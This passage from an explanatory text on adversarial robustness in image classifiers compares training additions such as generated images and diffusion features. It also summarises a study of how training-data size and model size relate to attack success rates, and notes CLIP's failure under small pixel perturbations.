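| Nothing | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| Generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| Diffusion features | 74.53% | 51.77% | 76.23% | 52.95% |
| Both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

For both networks, generated images raised robust accuracy more than the features did, but raised clean accuracy no more than the features did. The difference in clean accuracy is clearer for the transformer, which gained 0.9 points from 4 million images and 2.5 from the features. Using both gave the best results, although the images added less once the network had the features.

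Because every model started from DINOv3, each had also indirectly benefited from many more photographs than ImageNet contains. Yet the transformer without any additions had only 73.75% clean accuracy, about the same as the 73.0% of AdvXL's ViT-B/16, which was trained on ImageNet-1K from scratch. The training methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but training on more photographs before adversarial training does not seem to prevent the loss of clean accuracy.

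### More data without adversarial training

Large datasets might also make ordinary models more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified once they were altered.

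On average, ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the two effects together, the benefit of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the benefit of ten times as many weights fell only to 12.5. The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data were slightly less robust.

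These results concern a different kind of robustness, to visible alterations such as color shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, noise and changes of artistic style, with no limit on how far a pixel could change. The study did not use the model's gradients to find the worst-case alteration. It also did not vary the amount of data in adversarial training, since the only models it trained against alterations were three networks fine-tuned on the geometric patterns.

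Small worst-case changes are much harder to withstand. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million captioned photographs correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet images, but none after an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range.
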